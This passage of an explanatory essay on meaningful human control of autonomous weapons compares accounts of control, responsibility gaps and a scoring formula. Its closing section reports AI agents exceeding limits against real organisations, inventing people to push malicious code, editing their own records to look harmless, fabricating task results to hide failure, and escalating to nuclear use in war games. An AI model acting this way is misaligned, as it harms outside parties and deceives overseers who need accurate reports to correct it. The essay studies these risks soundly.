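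At the other extreme, they described a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the shots are for. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies on machines for what she knows about the aircraft, and a computer guides the missile after launch. They argued that she is in control because she combines this information with what she knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether to fire.

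From such cases they derived three components:

1. The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

Several people can share the knowledge that meaningful human control requires. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff who chose it, and each person is responsible for their own part. "Fire and forget" weapons also meet the requirement, although nobody can call them back, because trained operators understand how they behave and where they fail.

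An officer could apply this test today, which is an advantage over ICRAC's. But because the standard is taken from current practice, it is unlikely to reveal faults in that practice. Horowitz and Scharre count automatic air defences among the controlled weapons, noting that at least 30 countries have them and that they have raised few questions about legality. In a footnote, however, they cite the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 as a real case in which people may find nobody to hold accountable. The second component is also fairly easy to meet with bad information, since an officer who trusts an outdated label may have good reason to think her strike is lawful.

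### Does the weapon respond to human reasons?

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, approached the question through a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed for people. The theory holds that someone is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). A woman who takes a coat from a restaurant acts through such a process if she would have put it back had she noticed a stranger's name in the collar, but a sleepwalker who takes the coat does not.

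Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for controlling a machine. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by changing a fact that ought to matter, such as by asking whether the attack would stop if an ambulance pulled up beside the tank. "The system" includes the people and procedures around the weapon, so it doesn't matter whether the software or an operator notices the ambulance.

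The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly blame her for what it does. A manager who signs a form without understanding the weapon does not meet this condition, and neither does an engineer who understands the weapon but has no reason to think she is responsible for its use.

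A weapon could in principle meet both conditions without anyone approving the strike, and a human operator's approval does not ensure that it meets either. The account is also stricter than Chin and colleagues' definition of control. Munitions that reliably killed everyone in a district, as their commander wished, would meet that definition but fail this account, because they would not respond to any of the moral reasons against the killing.

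The tracking condition still needs some way to decide whose reasons count when people in the same army have conflicting reasons. A gunner may want to survive, while her general wants to take the bridge and their government wants a ceasefire. Progress in AI may also make it harder to meet both conditions at once. Software that could recognise a surrender, a field hospital or a change in the purpose of a battle would track human reasons better than today's image recognition, but any one person would probably find it harder to understand the software well enough to answer for it.

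### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC is the most practical of the three accounts. It treats control as whatever reduces or compensates for the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will strike and when. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where she uses it, and must exercise her own judgment and intent in each attack.

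Three kinds of measure help the user of an autonomous weapon keep meaningful control over it. First, the user or the weapon's designers can limit the types of target it attacks, where and how long it operates, and the size of the explosion, and can have it return or self-destruct if something goes wrong. Second, the user can control the surroundings by declaring an exclusion zone, putting up barriers or warning civilians to leave. Third, the user can supervise the weapon, with the power to veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

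Strict control measures of one kind can partly compensate for weak measures of another. A ship's crew cannot supervise each shot at a salvo of missiles, so the navy should restrict more tightly what the gun may shoot at and where. In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC asked experts in Stockholm to consider fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and the exercise suggested that no single combination of measures fits every case.

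But the study sets limits on these trade-offs. Earlier measures, such as those in design or mission planning, cannot replace measures at the point of use, because people can judge the particular attack only at that point. Supervision or direct approval is likely to be necessary in all circumstances when the targets are people, but might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances when the targets are objects. The study also warns that if people approve a machine's choice of target without scrutiny, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

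"Reasonable certainty" has no numerical threshold. An officer might consider an expected error rate of one strike in a hundred reasonable over an empty wood but reckless over a market.

### One jammed drone and three verdicts

Suppose an officer again sends a drone after tanks in a wood with no civilians, under the same tight limits as before: a small area, 20 minutes and armoured vehicles only. This time she can watch its video and call it off. In the twelfth minute, jamming cuts the link, and the drone carries on because her army has set it to. In the thirteenth minute, a tank crew climbs out with hands raised. In the fifteenth minute, the drone dives on the tank and kills the crew.

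Horowitz and Scharre would probably say that the officer had meaningful control, because she made a conscious decision and had good reason to expect only enemy tanks. This assumes that engineers had tested the drone under jamming and that she knew it would continue without her. Her inability to recall it would probably not change their view, since a gunner cannot recall a shell either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition leads to the opposite answer. Surrender is one of the strongest reasons not to attack, but it did not change what the drone did. Until jamming cut the officer off in the twelfth minute, she and the drone together could respond to a surrender, because she would have seen it and aborted the attack. The condition would be unmet even if the crew had fought on, because it concerns what the drone would have done if they had surrendered. The tracing condition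 is still met, because the officer understood the drone and her army chose its settings.

The comparison with a shell weakens this verdict a little, since a shell in flight can't respond to a surrender either. But the shell lands within a minute or so, while the drone could have kept searching for targets for eight minutes after it lost contact. Tracking is better treated as a matter of degree that depends partly on time.

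Under the study by SIPRI and the ICRC, the answer depends on whether the tank crews might have given up. According to the study, planners should assume that an enemy may jam the link, and should therefore rely more on target limits and fail-safe mechanisms. The officer's limits are tight and her targets are objects, so this might be one of the narrow cases that need no supervision. But another factor in the study is whether users can protect soldiers who have stopped fighting. If these crews had been surrounded for two days, surrender was likely, and she could not be reasonably certain that the drone would meet only tanks whose crews were still fighting. Setting the drone to abort when it lost its link would solve this problem, but a hard-pressed army would lose strikes it wants, such as the 42 useful ones in the earlier example of 60 jammed drones.

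Changing what the drone does after it loses the link changes the verdicts:

| What the drone does alone | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | SIPRI and the ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers for 20 seconds to a tank the officer had picked | Controlled | Largely controlled, with a blind spot of 20 seconds | Controlled, since a person chose the target |
| Searches a wood for armoured vehicles for eight minutes | Controlled, if she understood the drone and its setting | Not controlled where surrender is concerned | Depends on how likely surrender is |
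| Searches a town for armed people | Doubtful, because she can hardly know enough to ensure that the strike is lawful | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The first case qualifies as meaningful human control under all three accounts, and the last is doubtful at best. The accounts differ on the second because one concerns the decision to launch, another the weapon's response to changed facts, and the third the user's certainty about the effects. The phrase "meaningful human control" therefore doesn't by itself settle whether an army's drones may finish an attack alone.

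### Who answers for the dead crew?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow described the responsibility gap in a 2007 article. In his example, which resembles the drone in the wood, an AI-controlled aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow asks who could fairly be blamed.

The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits. The more the system learns and decides for itself, the less its actions follow from their code. The commander ordered the flight but did not choose the target, and it seems unfair to blame her for something she could neither predict nor prevent. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. Sparrow holds that waging war justly requires somebody to bear responsibility for the deaths, and he concludes that armies should not use the weapon if nobody can.

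The argument is weaker where a commander knowingly takes a risk. If the officer knew her drone could not recognise a surrender and launched it where surrender was likely, people can fairly blame her for the launch. Sparrow was also imagining machines much more independent than a drone that matches images. The gap in responsibility is widest when competent people have tested a weapon thoroughly and used it carefully, and it then does something none of them could have foreseen.

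Criminal law also leaves a gap in accountability. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes a warning that people who program or deploy an autonomous weapon may lack "the knowledge or intent" required to find them liable for serious violations. An officer could deserve blame for carelessness without having committed a war crime. This gap already exists for soldiers who make honest mistakes with ordinary weapons, but autonomy may make such cases more common.

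Horowitz and Scharre see accountability as the main reason to want meaningful human control. Their standard ensures that an identifiable person, who can answer for the decision, made an informed choice to use the weapon. It does not settle who is accountable for a malfunction that person had no reason to expect, and they acknowledge that accountability in different situations needs further research.

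The tracing condition closes the gap in a different way. If nobody understands the weapon well enough to answer for it, the weapon is not under meaningful human control and the army should not use it. This is close to Sparrow's conclusion. The condition prevents the gap but does not help once an army has used such a weapon anyway. The "at least one" person it requires could also be a junior operator who understood the drone but had no say in its settings.

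The measures that SIPRI and the ICRC recommend reduce the gap in responsibility but do not eliminate it. A tightly limited drone can do fewer things its user does not expect, and it is fairer to hold her responsible for what she could foresee.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that international law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, whether a person or a machine performed the act. If the strike on the tank crew was unlawful, their families' government could demand compensation without proving that any officer was at fault. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks, like Sparrow, that a human being should have to answer for each killing.

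### Vagueness, shared control and the cost of supervision

Critics often complain that "meaningful" is too vague to guide anyone. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude", and the case of the jammed drone supports their warning. Moyes replied for Article 36 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone defined the control they describe. Article 36 itself has called the phrase a placeholder. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) treats the ambiguity as constructive. Their *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* concedes that even supporters have not settled what the phrase requires.

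The law often uses vague standards, and these can become usable if enough cases become public. The rule of proportionality, for example, gives no figure for "excessive" harm, and officers learn what it means from manuals, investigations and court cases. "Meaningful human control" could in principle become clearer in the same way, but that process has hardly begun because states publish few of their reviews of new weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 complained that Britain published neither its reviews nor its rules of engagement.

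Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how NATO forces choose targets, raised a different objection in 2019. Armed forces spread control across the targeting cycle, among analysts, lawyers, commanders and crews, and have never given one person control over each shot. A pilot may release a bomb through cloud at coordinates that other people approved, without seeing the target or knowing much about it. If that counts as control, it is hard to see why the operator of an autonomous weapon should have to know more.

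Ekelhof's description is accurate, and it is a good argument against standards based only on the last person in the chain. In Minab, the most important errors were in the target records and the decision to set warnings aside. But somebody in the pilot's chain of command knows which building the bomb will hit. When a drone searches for its own target, nobody knows what it will hit, however many people helped plan the mission.

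Others object that control defeats the purpose of autonomy. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025), Bradley Boyd, a former US Army officer, asks at what point meaningful control removes so much autonomy that the weapon is no longer worth having. He argues that AI is unreliable outside the conditions it was trained on, and that people therefore have to control it so closely that it hinders more than it helps.

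Close supervision can require many people. The study by SIPRI and the ICRC includes a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run a group of robots safely, which is the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. One drone with one warhead needs three people, and forty such drones need 81. But much of the appeal of autonomous drones is that a few people can launch a great many.

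The objection is much weaker if control can take other forms. The officer with the drone in the wood still gets most of the military benefit of autonomy when she limits its area, time and target. Control would defeat the purpose of a munition that hunts people across a district for ten hours. But the standard's supporters want to prevent that kind of use, so they have no reason to treat this as a flaw.

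### Judgment, command, certification and mindfulness

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets the required level vary with the circumstances. Moyes preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general. A standard that depends entirely on context sets no minimum, and the armed force that wants to use the weapon usually decides how much judgment the context requires. In practice the two standards can be similar, since a commander who met all of Horowitz and Scharre's components would probably also have exercised appropriate judgment.

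Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats control as a series of human judgments made by three groups. Designers choose the training data and decide how the screen presents information. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and set its limits. Operators guide, watch and stop it, but in some ways have the least control. This view draws attention to people the public debate often ignores, such as an engineer whose unrepresentative images cause a weapon to misidentify targets. It also makes it easy for each group to assume that another has done the checking. In the drone case, the designers, commander and operator had all made reasonable judgments before the jamming began, but none of them could make the judgment needed in the thirteenth minute.

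Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues think in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" is the wrong word because it suggests a person micromanaging a machine that can do little for itself. They argue that as robots become more capable, an officer's role should move towards mission command, in which she leaves execution to her subordinates, including machines.

Mission command relies on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and his co-authors do not claim that machines fully qualify. They assess how far a machine can satisfy each principle of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. A lieutenant who lost radio contact would know that an order to destroy tanks did not cover a crew with their hands up. A drone that cannot work this out is not exercising initiative within its commander's intent. "Command" is a good description of how officers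 might one day direct more capable machines, but current weapons lack the understanding that command requires.

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in 2019. She noted that people make many targeting mistakes, especially under stress, and argued that an autonomous weapon should have to prove in rigorous testing that it performs better than they do. If a drone hit the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of attacks and pilots did so in 4 per cent, requiring a pilot would kill more people by mistake. The argument is strong where tests resemble combat, as they largely do for a gun that shoots down missiles. It is less convincing against an enemy who changes camouflage after the weapon is certified, because "No testing regime can predict every possible outcome", according to Just Security. Certification also cannot satisfy people who object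 to a machine choosing whom to kill, however accurate it is.

Holland Michel would replace "meaningful human control" with "mindful human control", under which the user is "present, conscious, and undistracted". He thinks that "meaningful" has become a matter of checklists and kill switches that nobody touches. A mindful user would notice when she was too tired to judge well, or when she wanted the machine to be right. The weapon could help by making her confirm from another source that no civilians are near the target before she approves an attack. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed something similar, which he calls "meaningful human deliberation".

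Mindfulness addresses the empty approval that other standards may allow. Holland Michel suggests that investigators could use it after an incident, by asking whether the user was attentive or simply trusted the AI. It is less useful as a rule for weapons. He writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which would seem to exclude most missile defence. An attentive officer can also be wrong if all her sources contain the same old error. And once the drone in the wood had lost its link, its operator could no longer affect what it did, however attentive he or she was.

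### Putting a number on control

A standard is easier to enforce if people can measure whether a weapon meets it. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook recommends assessing time, geography and discernment. The first two are simple to measure, for instance in square-kilometre-hours. Discernment, the ability to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, is much harder to express as a number.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* orders the parts of control by how they depend on one another. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits allow the user to predict what will happen, and accountability depends on all of them. A user who cannot predict the result has to fix an earlier step, such as her training or the size of the search area. This order helps identify where control failed, but it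 does not produce a score.

Nayak and colleagues do produce one, for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They give each weapon five scores between 0 and 1, depending on how well the state that deploys it understands it, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit its decisions afterwards. They then add the scores using fixed weights:

control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

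Override has the largest weight, but a plain sum lets high scores elsewhere make up for a low one. Take a weapon that its owners understand and predict perfectly, with hours to intervene and complete records, but that nobody can stop. It scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70. The table compares it with some of the cases that Nayak and colleagues scored or constructed:

| System | Understanding | Prediction | Override | Time | Audit | Total |
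|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Volt Typhoon, Chinese access to US infrastructure | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Invented weapon that nobody can override | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Invented weapon with a weak override | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Hypothetical defensive system with a kill switch | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

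The weapon that nobody can stop outscores every real operation they examined, all eleven of which fall between 0.19 and 0.66.

Whether 0.70 passes depends on the target. Nayak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R). π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which they set at 15 for illustration. With that R, the unstoppable weapon passes whenever π is below 0.6. For example, it passes if π is 0.5, because the threshold is then 0.63, but fails if π is 0.85, which raises the threshold to 0.875.

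The paper addresses this problem only in a footnote, which requires a weapon to also meet a separate minimum on every dimension. The footnote's example is the weapon with a weak override, whose score of 0.88 just exceeds the threshold of 0.875. The minimum for override is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93, so the unstoppable weapon fails against any target. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would also fail it, since a zero for override would make the product zero.

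But the proposed treaty text omits the separate minimums. Under it, a state can escape responsibility for harm if its weapon's total score exceeded the threshold and the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A government could therefore deploy a weapon against mostly military targets with no override, exceed the threshold, and avoid responsibility when the weapon did something nobody had programmed. A responsibility gap does the most damage in that situation. Adding the minimums to the treaty text would be a simple fix.

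The minimum scores for understanding, prediction, time and audit all equal π, so they fall to zero against a purely military target. A state could then use a weapon it did not understand at all, as long as it could stop the weapon. But such a state would have little basis for believing that the weapon would reach only military targets, so its estimate of π would be unreliable.

The method reproduces the three accounts' disagreement over the drone in the wood. The scoring rules give 0.5 for override when an abort depends on a channel that may fail. With perfect scores elsewhere, the drone would total 0.85, which passes easily when the targets are tanks in an empty wood. But its override score would fall below the separate minimum of 0.93, and the drone would also fail ICRAC's demand for a way to abort. Adding up the scores gives roughly the answer that Horowitz and Scharre would give, while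 checking each score separately gives the stricter one. The scores can't settle which answer is right, because someone first has to decide whether an abort is essential or merely desirable.

The scores are also uncertain. Nayak and colleagues describe their weights and thresholds as illustrative, and no panel of experts has set them. They asked three separate instances of a language model to score the same twelve cases from short summaries. The three sets of scores were close to one another but harsher than the authors' own. The highest score for a real operation fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and the hypothetical defensive system fell from 0.91 to between 0.80 and 0.82, below the 0.875 threshold it had previously cleared. None of the real operations was under meaningful control by either the authors' scores or the model's, but the well-governed hypothetical system passed only by the authors' scores.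 A government and an inspector who used the same rules in good faith could therefore still disagree about whether a weapon was legal.

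## Could an AI-run weapon act against its commanders' intentions?

The officer whose drone lost its link over the wood still knew that it would search for armoured vehicles for eight more minutes. Zweibelson and Harari fear that weapons might act against their users' intentions, leaving users unable to predict even that much. Most of the recent evidence for this fear comes from AI systems that do not aim or fire weapons. Whether that evidence applies to weapons depends on the kind of failure and the kind of software involved.

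### Misperception, bad goals and aims nobody gave

A weapon can have the right objective but misinterpret its surroundings, as when a munition sent after tanks dives on a tractor. Payne's 2018 distinction between machines that people direct and machines with their own motives does not cover this simpler fault. Other people can also cause such errors deliberately, and an enemy would look for ways to do so. In *Will machines make strategy?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Payne recounts how protesters in San Francisco found that they could strand a driverless Waymo car in the middle of the street by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet.

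A weapon can also identify its target correctly but follow a badly specified goal. The drone that killed the surrendering tank crew had found an armoured vehicle, as its settings required. Broader orders leave more room for this error. If a commander told a planning system to stop an enemy from crossing a river before Friday, it might breach a dam upstream, which would stop the enemy but also drown people in a town.

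Finally, an AI system might pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Researchers call this misalignment, though many also use the word for badly specified goals. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes alignment broadly as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have set (AISI, 2026). Unintended aims are possible because developers train general models on vast amounts of text and then reward them for completing tasks. The rewards can reinforce habits the developers never wanted, such as treating every rule as an obstacle.

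The image recogniser in a drone can misidentify objects, and its designers can give it a poor proxy for a lawful target. But it only turns pictures into scores. It makes no plans and has no information about who launched it or why, so it is hard to see how it could acquire an aim of its own. A general model can read orders, write code, send messages and revise a plan over many hours, so it can fail in the same two ways and also acquire an aim of its own.

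| Failure | Image recogniser in a drone | General model that plans operations | Would a clearer order prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Takes a tractor for a tank | Relies on an old record that labels a school as a barracks | No, but better sensors or data might |
| Badly specified goal | Attacks a tank whose crew has surrendered | Breaches a dam to stop a river crossing | Usually |
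| Aim nobody gave it | Very unlikely | Conceals failed strikes so that nobody replaces it | Only if the model obeyed the order |

### Language models as heads of state

Several research groups have asked language models to play national leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. The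 five models are also now obsolete.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Each model filled 14 seats, 12 against its rivals and two against itself, so Payne's percentages convert into these counts:

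| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when Payne's simulation replaced the model's chosen action with a more violent one, as it occasionally did to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. The model's own choices were not cautious either. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. But the counts include the effects of accidents, and some of the tactical strikes may have been accidental too.

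Eight of the options open to the models were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all eight of its seats in games with a deadline, but in only one of its six seats in games without one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was restrained.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much calmer answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy. Roughly half of the scenarios were crises in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. The models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these crises,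 and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

The two studies differ partly because they count differently. Payne counted whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28 per cent of such games, which is still far below 64 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which an opponent hit back, one side had to lose and time sometimes ran out.

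Jensen and colleagues' results on consistency are less reassuring. They asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference between countries may be sound strategy, but the disagreement between repeated runs of the same question is not, and it means a commander could not learn what such a system would do by asking it once.

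It is hard to infer from role-play how a deployed system would behave. Starting a nuclear war in a game has no consequences for the model, which may also detect that the scenario is a game. Payne also gave the leaders personalities in his prompts, describing one as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader, it wrote about its "unpredictable reputation", so some of what looks like a model's temperament came from the prompt. Neither study compared the models with people in the same situations, but Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

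The games also provide little evidence about disobedience, because a model playing a president can be reckless but has no superior to disobey. Claude went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level moves, which shows that a model can mislead. But it was misleading an opponent, as a general might well want it to, so the result does not show that a model would mislead its own side.

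### When the model has a superior

Xu, Li and colleagues tested obedience more directly in *Nuclear Deployed* (2025). They ran 14,400 simulations in which an AI agent could take a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike. They used 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models took the action without being instructed to, at rates between 13 and 99 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in the war scenarios. According to Fujimoto and Benz, stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

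Those high rates come from agents that were free to decide, so they too are mainly evidence of poor judgment. When the rules required permission, GPT-4o still took the catastrophic action in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. This much lower rate is the relevant one for disobedience, but it comes from text simulations with a model that developers have long since surpassed, so it is a poor guide to current models.

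Better evidence comes from an accident in a test of hacking skills in July 2026. AISI had asked agents built on seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its Claude Mythos 5 model, which was used in 43 runs overall. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into public software and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human reviewer refused to approve it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

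The agents came up with the deception themselves, but they were still trying to complete the task AISI had set, so they had not adopted a purpose of their own. The goal was in many ways badly specified. The task was hard, a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training. But the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent had the information it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond its limits.

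A soldier who shot hostages to clear a building faster would also be pursuing his assigned aim, but his commander would still say he had acted against her intentions. The means matter as much as the aim, so this incident is evidence that current models can act against what their users want.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test for AISI in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. An army therefore could not rely on questioning a model about the rules of engagement, since the model might answer correctly and then break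 them.

The tendency to dismiss targets as simulated would be particularly dangerous in war. Armed forces rehearse constantly, often on the systems they would use in combat, so it would often be reasonable for a military model to treat its inputs as part of an exercise. In 1979 American officers briefly had the opposite problem, when an exercise looked like a real attack.

Misperception played a larger part in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. In each case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. By contrast, the agent in AISI's most serious case edited its earlier activity to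 look harmless. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests such conduct is rare, although most of those transcripts came from situations with little opportunity for it. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

AISI reported that several of the attempts in the British test came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier that would reliably hold back a more capable model. The risk will probably rise as models become more capable unless such barriers improve.

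### Can testing and caution prevent it?

Armies can use narrow software, rather than a general model, to recognise a tank. They can freeze the software before launch and test it on tens of thousands of pictures for which the right answer is known. This is a strong reply for munitions and ship's guns, because it practically rules out unintended goals and lets engineers measure how often the software misidentifies targets, at least in conditions that resemble the test pictures.

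Testing works less well for a model that plans operations. Jensen and colleagues had no set of correct answers for their crisis scenarios, because even experts disagree about what a state should do. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model ignored a requirement for permission in 1 per cent of cases, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the fault never appeared in 100 independent test runs. Testers would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 30,000 if it occurred once in 10,000 cases. Even then, the result would help only if the model behaved in combat as it did in the tests.

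Commanders also have good reason to reject a weapon that does not do what they want, especially one that might turn on their own troops. But they can do so only if they notice its failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models tasks that their environment made difficult or impossible. The agents typically concealed their failure by guessing results, substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, or fabricating files, without reporting that they had done so. Instructions in the prompt reduced this only a little. If a similar agent were told to confirm the destruction of a bridge that cloud had hidden from every satellite, it might report a made-up success. The commander would then have false evidence that the system was reliable.

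In Anthropic's simulation of one of its four incidents, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at what the company called "concerning rates". Newer models also did better in the replays of the British test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If training explains it, the problem may shrink with each generation of models, but if awareness does, the tests have become less informative, and good results would be weak evidence of how a model will behave in the field.

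AISI cautions that its incident involved a small number of events under unusual conditions, with the misuse filters off, and that it cannot say how likely such conduct is elsewhere. Those filters are normally on for commercial users, but an army might remove some of them because a model that refused to help plan an attack would be of little use to its targeting staff.

### What the model would have to control

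Misperception or bad goals can cause a wrongful strike by any weapon that fires without approval, including those already in service. A model with an unintended aim would need much more to carry out a plan of several steps. It would need the authority to launch or direct weapons, or some way to take it, and enough time between human checks to complete the plan. It would also need some influence over what its supervisors saw, such as control of the reports on its own strikes, and they would have to be unable to shut it down in time.

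Kempkey and colleagues describe how a long war could create these conditions. A government that had lost many officers and officials might use AI in their place for intelligence, coordination and decisions. With many AI systems and people interacting, supervisors might struggle to notice a problem, identify which system caused it, and intervene. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis and add that the danger would be much smaller if AI assisted officials instead of replacing them.

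Current weapons and military software mostly have either the authority to strike without approval or general intelligence, but not both. A loitering munition can strike without approval, but its recognition software cannot plan. The Maven targeting system has included a general model, Claude, but people approve the strikes. Command software comes closest to combining the two. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have built programs that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose whole sequences of attack. The contractors have also formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz think such tools will probably come to include the most advanced models.

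The Pentagon is pursuing the same idea on a larger scale through its joint command strategy, JADC2, which aims to connect sensors and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace and use AI to analyse the information they share. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications, so an AI model in that network could affect what a president knew before ordering a launch.

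A model may also gain authority that nobody formally gave it. Rivera and colleagues thought agents that advise people were safer than agents that act by themselves. But they warned that people who came to rely on an agent might carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation, which would effectively leave the agent in charge. A hurried reviewer would probably approve a false target whether the software had proposed it by mistake or deliberately.

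## What have governments agreed to keep under human control?

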